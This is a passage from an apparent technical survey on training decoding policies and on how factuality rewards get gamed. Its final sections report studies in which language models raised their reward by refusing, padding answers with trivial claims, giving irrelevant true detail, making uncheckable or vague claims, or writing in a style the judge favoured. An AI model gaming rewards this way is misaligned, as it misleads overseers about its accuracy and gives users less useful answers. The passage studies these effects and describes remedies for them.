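$$r_t+\gamma\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})}Q_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+1},a)$$

by minimising the squared difference. Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and $\bar\theta$ stands for the weights of a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target from jumping after every update.

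The set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ contains only the actions to which the imitation network gives a probability above a threshold κ. This restriction makes the method batch-constrained Q-learning. Without it, the maximum can come from an overestimated value for an action that is rare in the data. Suppose "off" is common in the data for some state, and the Q-function correctly values it at 0.6. If "on" is rare there, its estimated value might be 3 by accident. The maximum would be 3, and training would carry the error into the values of earlier tokens. If neither action passes the threshold, the program uses the one to which the imitation network gives the higher probability. When the trained policy runs, it takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

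Because there are only two actions, at most one can pass when κ is 0.5 or above, so the policy follows the imitation network and the Q-function has no effect. A κ below 0.5 can still exclude the action with the higher expected reward. Under the reward table, that action is contrasting whenever the probability $p$ that a token needs it exceeds 1/3. But if κ is 0.4 and the imitation network correctly estimates $p$ at 0.35, the restriction rules out contrasting. The method section of the preprint gives no value for κ.

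### What the Q-function adds when the text is fixed

Unlike a classifier, a Q-function can learn how contrasting at one token affects later tokens. Whether ActLCD's Q-function can learn this from its stored data depends on how the data were collected.

Suppose the training program steps through a finished answer. The next state is whatever comes next in the stored text, whichever action the program considers. Both actions then have the same future term, $\gamma F$, where $F$ is the best permitted value in the next state. Using the expected rewards from ActLCD's table,

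$$Q(s_t,\text{on})=2p-1+\gamma F$$

$$Q(s_t,\text{off})=2-7p+\gamma F$$

The difference is $9p-3$, which does not depend on $F$. Contrasting is therefore better when $p>1/3$, just as it would be if there were no later tokens. Apart from the restriction by κ, the policy has become a reward-aware classifier, which weights its right and wrong decisions by a reward table.

A two-token answer with γ = 0.9 shows the difference between fixed text and text that responds to the action. In the fixed case, the first token needs contrasting with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.2. The second token's best value is 0.6, which comes from leaving contrasting off. In the responsive case, the first token needs contrasting with probability 0.25, but contrasting there lowers the probability that the second token needs it from 0.5 to 0.05. The second token's best value is then 1.65, compared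 with 0 if contrasting is left off at the first token.

| Case | Action at first token | Reward now | Future term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | On | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Fixed text | Off | −0.80 | 0.54 | −0.26 |
| Responsive text | On | −0.50 | 1.49 | 0.99 |
| Responsive text | Off | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With fixed text, the gap between the actions is 0.60 with or without the future term. With responsive text, "off" has the higher immediate reward but "on" has the higher total reward. Learning this requires labelled continuations generated under both actions.

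The preprint also leaves open how wrong actions get into the data. Zhang and colleagues use each token's label as the logged action, so the action always matches the label. If the data contain only these actions, every reward is +1 or +2, and the penalties of −1 and −5 never appear. The Q-function would then value "off" one point above "on" wherever the restriction allows both. With κ at 0.3, the policy would switch contrasting on only when $p$ reached 0.7, far above the intended 1/3.

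There are at least two ways to supply the missing actions. A program could read the reward for both actions from the table at every token. This requires no new text, but the result is again the reward-aware classifier. Or it could try both actions while generating text and have GPT-4o annotate the results, which would make the future term informative. Tuning the reward table raised recall from 61% to 91%, which suggests that the penalties had some effect, but the default table may also have had different rewards for correct actions.

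The state must also contain enough information for the future terms to be equal. Suppose two tokens look the same to the policy, but only one starts a false span. That token is labeled "on" and followed by more false tokens. A Q-function trained on such data could attribute those later errors to contrasting.

The preprint is also ambiguous about when the reward arrives. It describes a cumulative reward that the program updates at the end of decoding, but the formula uses an immediate reward at each token. If the total arrived only at the end and the text were fixed, both actions would have equal values at every earlier token, and the policy would not learn which to choose there. The immediate reward is therefore the more sensible reading.

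This argument comes from analysing the formulas, and Zhang and colleagues do not report it as a result. The first version of the preprint, from May 2025, describes the same two stages. The EMNLP paper, or the code that Zhang and colleagues promise to release on acceptance, may describe a way of collecting data that changes the conclusion. Comparing the trained policy with a calibrated classifier that switches contrasting on when its predicted probability is above 1/3 would test the argument directly. If the two perform equally well, the classifier is the better choice because it is simpler to train and check.

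Another weakness of offline training is that the policy's own contrasting changes the text once it runs, so it may reach states that the stored answers don't contain. The threshold κ doesn't prevent this because it only excludes unusual actions.

### REINFORCE with a final reward

Su and colleagues avoid the problem of fixed text by generating new answers during training. Each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and REINFORCE then adjusts the policy. With an entropy bonus, the update is

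$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\left[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)+\beta\,\nabla_\theta H\right]$$

Here η is the learning rate, $R$ the reward, $b$ the baseline and $x_t$ what the policy sees at token $t$. $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, not of the language model's next token, and β sets how strongly the update favours spreading probability across several actions. The per-prompt policy makes one choice, so its sum has one term. Su and colleagues do not state the form of the baseline or the value of β. A common baseline is the average reward for the prompt.

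The per-token policy gives each of its four temperatures a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As an example of one update for one choice, suppose all four scores are 0, so each temperature has a probability of 0.25. The policy samples a temperature of 0.5, the answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the baseline is 0.7, so $R-b$ is 0.3. The derivative of the chosen temperature's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, or 0.75. The derivative with respect to each other score is minus that temperature's probability, or −0.25.

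Multiplying by 0.3, with a learning rate of 1 for convenience, changes the scores to 0.225 and −0.075. If the answer had been wrong, $R-b$ would have been −0.7 and the scores −0.525 and 0.175. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Before | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 (chosen) | 0.250 | 0.310 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.286 |
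| 1.25 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.286 |

The failure changes the probabilities more than the success does, because success was the expected result. The entropy bonus has no effect on the first update, since equal probabilities already have the highest entropy. On the next update, it would lower the favoured temperature's score slightly, by 0.006 if β is 0.1. In a real policy, the update changes the network's weights instead of changing the scores directly, so it also affects choices in similar states.

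The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. Suppose every temperature solves a problem 70% of the time, so the policy has nothing to learn from it. Without a baseline, the average squared multiplier is 0.7. With a baseline of 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, a reduction of 70%.

Even so, a per-token policy has to learn from very noisy updates. Su and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,092 tokens, and the same $R-b$ multiplies the gradient for every choice in an answer. One bad choice near the end therefore makes thousands of harmless choices less likely. They could not train the per-token policy stably until they made two changes.

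Training excluded prompts whose rewards were extremely sparse or noisy. If a problem has a 1% chance of success under every decoding setting, 100 attempts produce about one correct answer, and the update reinforces whatever choices the policy happened to make in that attempt. Removing such prompts saves computation and reduces noise, but the policy gets no practice on the hardest problems. A designer should filter only the training prompts and keep the hard ones in the test set.

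They also masked tokens for which the model's top probability exceeded 0.95, meaning that those tokens didn't count in the update. The temperature has little effect at such a token. To simplify, suppose there are only two candidates:

| Top probability at temperature 1 | Chance of the other token at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 31% | 40% | 42% |

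If 400 of an answer's 500 tokens are this predictable, masking them removes 80% of the terms from the sum but should remove much less of the useful signal.

Small chances of picking a less likely token can still add up. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, sampling at a temperature of 1.25 picks another token about 2.5% of the time, or about ten times in 400 such tokens, while greedy decoding always picks the top one. Because masking excludes these tokens from training, the policy's behaviour there depends on what it learned elsewhere. A designer could instead use greedy decoding wherever the mask applies, so that the policy's untrained choices can't do harm.

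The per-prompt policy doesn't need new answers for every update, because it makes only one choice and the language model never changes. A program can sample several answers under each of the six settings, store the average rewards and train the policy on those. Here, stored data work as well as new answers, as long as they cover every setting.

### PPO with a composite reward

Bhardwaj and colleagues also generate new text during training, but use proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. This method can use the same batch of text for several updates, and it removes the incentive to move far from the policy that generated the batch. Let ρ be the probability of a logged action under the current policy divided by its probability when the text was generated. The part of the objective that trains the actions is the average over tokens of

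$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The advantage $A_t$ is positive if the action turned out better than expected. Clipping replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. Their runs set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If an action's advantage is 0.5, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 raises the term from 0.5 to 0.6, but raising ρ further to 1.3 leaves the term at 0.6. If the advantage is −0.5, the term stops increasing once ρ falls below 0.8.

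Their policy network has two layers and a hidden size of 256. It draws raw values for temperature and top-p from normal distributions, so ρ is the new probability density divided by the old one at the value drawn. Suppose the distribution for the raw temperature value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the value drawn is 0.5. Moving the mean to 0.1 makes ρ about 1.197, just below the limit, but moves the temperature at the centre of the distribution only from 0.70 to about 0.725.

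To compute advantages, the policy also learns a value function $V$, and the program measures the surprise at each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the current and later surprises, multiplying each by γλ for every token of delay, where λ is a second decay factor. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, a surprise 50 tokens later keeps less than 5% of its size, and one 100 tokens later keeps about 0.2%. A reward at the end of a long summary therefore influences early choices almost entirely through the value function, which has to learn to predict that reward from the opening words.

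The full objective subtracts 0.5 times the squared error of the value function and adds 0.01 times the policy's entropy. Each run used only 100 prompts, which is very few for learning such predictions. Bhardwaj and colleagues report how the average reward changed between the first and last evaluation of each run:

| Frozen model | How-to guides | Scientific articles | Book chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
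| Granite, 2 billion parameters | +23% | −4% | +22% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | −44% | +54% | +57% |

The paper describes the training as stable, but the reward fell in two of the six runs. On scientific articles, it also fell under two of the five alternative rewards tried with Granite. Percentage changes can look large when the initial reward is small, but the fact that the reward sometimes fell suggests that 100 prompts are too few for dependable learning.

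In the Qwen run on how-to guides, reward fell by 44% during training, yet the learned policy's reported score was still higher than that of a fixed temperature of 0.3. Some of this advantage may have existed before training. If the policy's raw outputs start near zero, it samples at a temperature of around 0.7 and a top-p of around 0.9 before any training. Comparing the trained policy with the untrained one would show how much training contributed.

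### Training a scorer for candidate tokens

Instead of learning which decoding setting to use, a network can learn the values of the candidate tokens themselves. Mudgal and colleagues derive the rule for their prefix scorer, $p(z)e^{\lambda V(z)}$, from an objective with a reward term and a penalty for departing from the frozen model. Let $V(z)$ be the expected final reward if token $z$ comes next and the frozen model writes the rest. The advantage of a next-token distribution π is the increase in expected reward over the frozen model:

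$$A=\sum_z\pi(z)V(z)-\sum_z p(z)V(z)$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$D=\sum_z\pi(z)\log\frac{\pi(z)}{p(z)}$$

The KL-regularised objective is $J=\lambda A-D$, where a larger λ puts more weight on reward. To find the best π, let $q(z)=p(z)e^{\lambda V(z)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $q$ into the objective gives

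$$J=\log Z-\lambda\sum_z p(z)V(z)-\sum_z\pi(z)\log\frac{\pi(z)}{q(z)}$$

Only the last sum, the divergence between π and $q$, depends on π. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so $q$ is the unique best choice of π.

In the earlier example, a faulty model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.665 and "Canberra" 0.245. With a value of 1 for "Canberra", 0 for the other cities and λ = 2, the objective compares three options:

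| Next-token distribution | Probability of "Canberra" | $A$ | $D$ | $2A-D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.245 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal $q$ | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.452 |
| Always "Canberra" | 1 | 0.755 | 1.408 | 0.103 |

Always picking "Canberra" earns the most reward, but at this λ the penalty outweighs the extra gain.

The result is optimal for one token at a time, because $V$ is calculated as if the frozen model will write the rest of the answer without further guidance. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this is more restrictive than optimising the whole answer at once.

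They trained the scorer in two ways. The first, adapted from an earlier system called FUDGE, has the frozen model write complete texts and trains the score of every partial text towards the final reward $r$, by minimising $\tfrac12(V-r)^2$. For the example, the reward is 1 if the model happens to write "Canberra" and 0 otherwise, so the scorer has to average over many samples to reach 0.245. The other method, CD-Q, computes the average from the frozen model's probabilities. Before the last token, its target is

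$$\sum_z p(z)V(z)$$

and at the end it is the actual reward. Once the scorer has the right values for the three completed sentences, the target for the unfinished one is 0.245 straight away. CD-Q can also learn from texts that the frozen model didn't write. When the reward was simply the length of the reply, Mudgal and colleagues found the FUDGE scorer's predictions much noisier than CD-Q's.

In CD-Q, the alternatives lead to different texts, so the Bellman target also includes the value of continuing with "Canberra", even if the stored text contains only "Sydney". But in the fixed-text version of ActLCD, both actions lead to the same next token.

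The scorer can also rank blocks of text. The program samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens from the frozen model, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. In the length experiment, sampling six blocks at a time gave about the same reward and divergence as sampling 50 complete replies and keeping the best. Longer blocks gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence in tests of blocks up to 32 tokens long. The frozen model generates every block, so each token is still one it would plausibly produce, but the selection still favours text that the scorer overrates.

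*Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach with a system called CriticControl. In reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. CriticControl uses frozen GPT-2 models as the actor and trains only the critic. For topic control, another language model rates how relevant a finished text is to the requested topic, and this rating is the reward. Training minimises the square of the generalised advantage estimate (GAE), a weighted sum of the critic's prediction errors. To train the critic on a wide range of texts, Kim and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2.

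When generating, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the ratio of the next value to the current one:

$$p'(z)=p(z)\,\frac{V(\text{text with }z)}{V(\text{text so far})}$$

This is Bayes' rule if $V$ is the probability that the finished text will have the desired property. Suppose the critic's value is 0.6 if the sentence continues with "Canberra" and 0.1 if it continues with any other city. The current value is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each continuation, which is 0.222. The probability of "Canberra" therefore rises from 0.245 to 0.66, and that of "Sydney" falls from 0.665 to 0.30.

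CriticControl saves computation by adjusting the probabilities of only the ten most probable tokens. Dividing by the current value keeps these probabilities on the same scale as those of the other tokens. Tokens ranked below the top ten can't benefit from a high value, which limits the method in much the same way as the cut-off limits layer contrasting.

The critic's values also depend on how the rest of the text is generated. If the training texts are sampled at a temperature of 2, the values describe continuations at that temperature, while the topic experiments generated text greedily. The ratio cancels this error if it changes all candidates' values by the same factor, which is not guaranteed. Human judges still rated 89% of the texts from the medium-sized GPT-2 as on topic, and 73% when the topics were new to the critic. Kim and colleagues tested control of topic, sentiment and toxicity,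 not truthfulness. Factuality is harder to predict, since the critic has to estimate from a half-written sentence whether the finished claim will be true.

A token scorer could also help train a decoding policy. For each temperature, a program can add up the candidates' values, weighted by their probabilities at that temperature. For the faulty model, this gives 0 for greedy decoding, 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.245 at 1. Training could then compare all the policy's actions at every token without generating any continuations, although the comparison would be only as good as the scorer.

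### Learning temperature jointly with the model

*Look Inward to Explore Outward*, from February 2026, trains the model's weights along with the temperature policy because temperature affects what the model learns. At a low temperature, the model mostly repeats outputs that were already likely, and at a high one, many of its attempts fail. The best temperature can change from token to token and as the model improves.

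At each token, a small network reads the hidden state and first decides whether to keep the previous temperature. If it decides on a change, it draws a number $z$ between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over that range, and sets

$$\tau=\tau_{\min}+z(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

With a range from 0.6 to 1.4, for example, a $z$ of 0.25 gives a temperature of 0.8. The option to keep the previous temperature avoids random changes that would only add noise. However, the formula for the network includes the hidden state but not the previous temperature, so the network has to choose whether to keep that temperature without having its value as an input.

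Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function. Like FSPO, it compares several answers to each problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Both policies use an answer's advantage for all their choices in that answer, with the same clipping as PPO.

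The program updates the two policies in turn, first the language model with the recorded temperatures held fixed, then the temperature policy with the recorded tokens held fixed. If it updated both at once, each policy's learning problem would change as the other policy changed. The program must also compute each token's probability at the temperature used to sample it. In the first example, the model drew "Canberra" at a temperature of 0.5, where its probability was 0.867. Using 0.665, its probability at temperature 1, would give the wrong update.

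The jointly trained four-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 39.6% for a model trained at the best fixed temperature. The gain could come from better exploration during training, better temperatures during the test, or both. Testing the jointly trained model at a fixed temperature would help separate these effects. To keep the model frozen, a designer can skip the token update and train only the temperature policy, which turns the method into ordinary on-policy training of a decoding policy.

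### Choosing a procedure

The right procedure depends mainly on whether an action changes the later text, how quickly the reward arrives and whether the model's weights may change.

| Procedure | Fits when | Main requirement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-aware classifier | Token labels exist and the stored text is fixed | Calibrated probabilities near the reward threshold | Misses effects on later tokens |
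| Batch-constrained Q-learning | New text is too costly during training, but actions affect later text | Stored, labelled texts generated under each action | Weak data coverage, or a κ that leaves nothing to decide |
| REINFORCE | A program can check finished answers cheaply | Many new answers and a good baseline | Very noisy updates for per-token choices |
| PPO | The reward is graded, or the settings are continuous | Enough prompts to train the value function | Poor credit for early choices in long texts |
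| Prefix scorer or critic | The frozen model ranks good tokens too low | A second network during generation | Scorer errors directly change which tokens appear |
| Joint training | The model's weights may change | Computation for full reinforcement learning | Switching off the policy does not restore the old model |

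## How factuality rewards are gamed

An answer can earn a high factuality reward by containing very little, repeating the obvious, changing to a safer subject, making claims that nobody can check, or using a style that the scoring model rates highly. Researchers have studied all five, mostly by training a language model's weights or by testing a scoring method on its own. Their results show which answers score highly under each reward, but a decoding policy has fewer ways to produce those answers than a model whose weights are being trained.

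### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks how Canberra became the capital of Australia, and a model could give any of four answers:

- The full answer covers the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, the rule in the constitution, the choice of site, the design competition and Parliament's move. It makes 12 claims and gets one date wrong.
- The short answer makes two true claims, that Canberra is the capital and that it was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne.
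- The padded answer adds ten trivial claims to the short one, such as "Canberra is a city" and "Canberra has residents". All 12 claims are true.
- The refusal is "I don't know how Canberra became the capital" and makes no claims about the city.

The combined reward below comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. For an answer with $F$ true claims out of $T$, it is $F/(T+1)$ plus terms for detail and relevance, weighted here at 0.01 and 0.1. We assume that only the full answer earns the relevance bonus.

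| Answer | Precision | True claims | All-or-nothing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one error | 0.92 | 11 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Short | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Padded | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Refusal | Undefined | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Precision ranks the short and padded answers joint first, and counting true claims favours the padded one. The all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for an answer without errors, is 1 for every answer except the full one, which tells the reader most but contains a wrong claim. Only the combined reward ranks the full answer first, and only narrowly. With a second wrong claim, the full answer would drop to 0.89, below the padded one, and the relevance bonus would have to be about 0.16 for it to rank first again.

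### Saying less or refusing

Each extra claim in an answer is another chance to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 81% with two claims, 28% with 12, and 100% for a refusal, which makes no claims.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on their strictest reward alone, which was 1 if a judge model found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in an answer, and 0 otherwise. The share of its answers that passed rose from 0.21 to 0.41, but the answers covered less of the information the questions called for. A second model, with eight billion parameters, went from making 19.4 claims per answer to making 8.6. In early runs its answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

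Their main remedy was a checklist for each question. Two large models each listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists and marked each point as required or optional. Coverage, $C$, is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. The optional points add up to 0.2 more, but only once the answer has all the required ones. An answer with four of five required points scores 0.64. The full reward is

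$$0.5G+0.4C+0.1R$$

where $G$ is the all-or-nothing support score and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, with a separate test of creative writing, the results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Reward used in training | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
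| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |
| Support, checklist, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |

The checklist can be gamed too. When it was the only reward, the model covered more points, but far fewer of its answers were fully supported. Training with both the checklist and the factuality reward improved on the original model on every reported measure, but lost much of the gain in support that the factuality reward produced alone. The coverage figures may overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same kind of checklist for training and testing. The creative-writing test doesn't have this problem.

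The formula still has a weakness, because $G$ remains all-or-nothing. Suppose the checklist for the Canberra question has five required points and no optional ones. The full answer covers all five but contains an error, so it scores 0.32 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 0.42. A refusal scores 0.5, unless the penalty for short answers applies. Replacing $G$ with precision would raise the full answer to 0.88 and leave the short answer, which covers one point, at 0.56. The published version may have worked anyway because most of the original model's answers contained an unsupported sentence and so had a $G$ of 0. The scores of those answers differ only through coverage and relevance.

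*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also used an all-or-nothing reward, but lost much less content. A program retrieves passages about the question, and a verifier model compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a refusal earns 1. In long answers from the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, training cut the share of unsupported claims from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, total claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

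The model did learn to refuse short questions. After training, it declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 28% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. The abstract gives these falls as 44.4% and 21.7%, which are percentage points; the relative falls are 62% and 43%. The published percentages imply that correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was as high as before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

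Since a refusal always earns 1, the reward alone gives the model no reason to answer anything. What holds it back is a KL penalty, under which the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. Right answers and refusals earn the same reward, so their ratio stays the same as the wrong answers disappear. With invented starting probabilities, this gives:

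| Question | Before: right / wrong / refusal | After: right / refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Partly known | 20% / 78% / 2% | 91% / 9% |
| Almost unknown | 0.5% / 97.5% / 2% | 20% / 80% |

Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how one reward can produce answers to some questions and refusals to others. The result also depends on a strong enough KL penalty. In one comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a KL weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented them. The safe value probably varies between models, since their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001.

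Several differences could explain why this reward did less damage than the one Wang, Yang and colleagues tested. It penalised only contradictions, whereas theirs also penalised unsupported statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. They also counted correct claims, which doesn't show whether an answer still includes the most important points.

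A precision reward doesn't always shorten answers, either. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on their precision term alone, true claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0 and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. Part of the reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator of the term, $F/(T+1)$. An answer consisting of one true claim scores only 0.5, while an answer consisting of ten true claims scores 0.91.

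The score for an answer without claims also matters. Li and colleagues set their truthfulness reward to 0 for such answers, which removes the incentive to refuse. They also describe a variant that scores only claims outside the question's checklist and gives the full reward of 1 if there are none. A refusal would then receive the full truthfulness reward, and only the checklist terms would lower its total reward.

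### Adding trivial or repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed how easily padding raises claim-based precision. They wrote five sample biographies full of trivial claims and five that repeated easy facts, had the open model Mistral-7B write more in each style, and fine-tuned models on the results. They then scored the fine-tuned models' biographies with FActScore, first on its own and then with Core, a filter for trivial and repeated claims:

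| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is an old, small model with little factual knowledge, but its biographies in the trivial style scored well above ordinary ones from Mistral. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one true fact to repeat. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false and then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences added, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

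Core runs after a text is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It starts with a few facts that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists". It then estimates the probability $P$ that a claim is true given only those facts, and gives the claim a weight of $-\log P$. For example, "Canberra is a city" would have a weight of 0.01 if its probability were 0.99, and "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927" would have a weight of 3.0 if its probability were 0.05. Core excludes claims that the starting facts imply and, from the rest, selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another.

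The weights also help against a writer who lists every possible answer. Suppose a text states that a coin landed both heads and tails. Splitting this into two claims gives a precision of 50%, since one must be true. Core can instead keep the combined claim, which is false, so the precision is 0.

The filter usually has little effect on ordinary text. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied it to claims produced by several splitting methods, FActScore changed by less than two percent in all but one case, where it fell by almost four percent. But on medical questions, Jiang and colleagues' score for ordinary Mistral answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

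Core would remove the ten trivial claims from the padded Canberra answer, but the two that remain are true, so the answer's precision would still be 1. A reward that uses Core therefore still needs a term for coverage, or a short answer will score as high as a fuller one. Jiang and colleagues tested Core only as an evaluation measure and warn that it may not stop every kind of gaming.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn to game factuality rewards in this way without being shown examples. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the version trained on their all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9. They read the outputs and found that the VeriScore version tended to replace specific detail with general, obviously true statements.

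### True but irrelevant detail

In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to provide information about immigration law instead, and then listed many correct facts about that law. The reply had high precision and a large number of true claims, but it hardly answered the question.

They then trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with different parts of their combined reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new answer to one from the original model:

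| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail (0.01), relevance (0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail (0.1), relevance (0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

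Adding the detail term to precision improved both factuality measures but gave the worst win rate in the table. Someone who looked only at precision and claim counts would have picked that model as best. The relevance term solved most of the problem and lowered precision by a few points, but it was too weak when the weight on detail rose to 0.1.

The relevance term was a comparison by a small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement also held when GPT-4o judged the results, so it is less likely that the trained model had only learned the small judge's quirks. However, the two judges may share some preferences, and no people checked the answers.

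A general preference for relevant answers doesn't identify what an answer has left out. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a similar reward that combined support, the number of supported sentences and relevance. After training, their Qwen3-4B model made more claims than the original (19.9 instead of 16.0) but covered slightly less of the checklist. Using a checklist in the reward addresses omissions more directly, but someone has to produce one for every training question.

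### Claims the verifier cannot check

When a scorer finds no evidence for or against a claim, it can count the claim as false, leave it out of the score, or accept it. The all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues accepts it. To save time, they collected up to ten web pages for each question before training, and the verifier checked each answer against only the eight passages that best matched it. An answer that gives the wrong year for Parliament's move to Canberra will probably get a reward of 0 because the passages contradict it, while one that invents a story about the architect sketching the city on a train will probably get 1 because the passages don't mention it.

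The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this much. In the final test, the researchers counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it, so invented stories counted as errors. By that measure, incorrect claims per biography fell from about 21 to 5. The result may be less reassuring for subjects with little reference material, since the test used people and things with documents available.

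Letting unknown claims pass means that a failed search doesn't turn a true claim into an error. But how the reward uses the verdicts also matters. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model responded with correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

A scorer encourages vagueness if it leaves out claims it can't check. "Canberra has a special place in national life" is too vague to verify, so it can replace a risky sentence without lowering precision. Counting unsupported claims as false doesn't help if the scorer never extracts a claim from the sentence. Scoring against a checklist of required points does help, because vague sentences cover none of them.

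Some scorers use no outside evidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned each claim into a question and sampled a language model's answer 20 times. In their example, the model gives 1955 as a birth year with probability 0.7 and 1953 with probability 0.3. The score is the average confidence of a sampled answer, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. But if the model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" with probability 0.9 and "Canberra" with probability 0.1, the score is 0.82 even though the likelier answer is wrong. Training on such a score favours subjects on which the model answers consistently, even when those answers are false.

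Tian and colleagues used FActScore to count their models' correct and incorrect claims separately. A model that avoids errors by being vague can keep its precision high, but it will make fewer correct claims, which the separate counts show. These counts don't help with errors in the scorer itself, so a designer also needs people to check a sample. Using figures from the original FActScore work, Tian and colleagues put the cost of human checking at about $2,000 for 505 biographies, or roughly $4 each.

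### Wording that a model judge favours

A judge model can respond to the style of an answer as well as its content. Chen, Asai and colleagues had a model rate the overall quality of answers from 0 to 10 and trained on the ratings. The share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 because the judge gave more weight to thorough coverage.

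Even when the reward was a 0 to 10 rating specifically for factual correctness, the trained model picked up a style that the verifier tended to rate highly. A pass or fail score for the whole answer was harder to exploit, since better wording can't earn part of a point. But another binary score, which gave 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5, was still sensitive to style.

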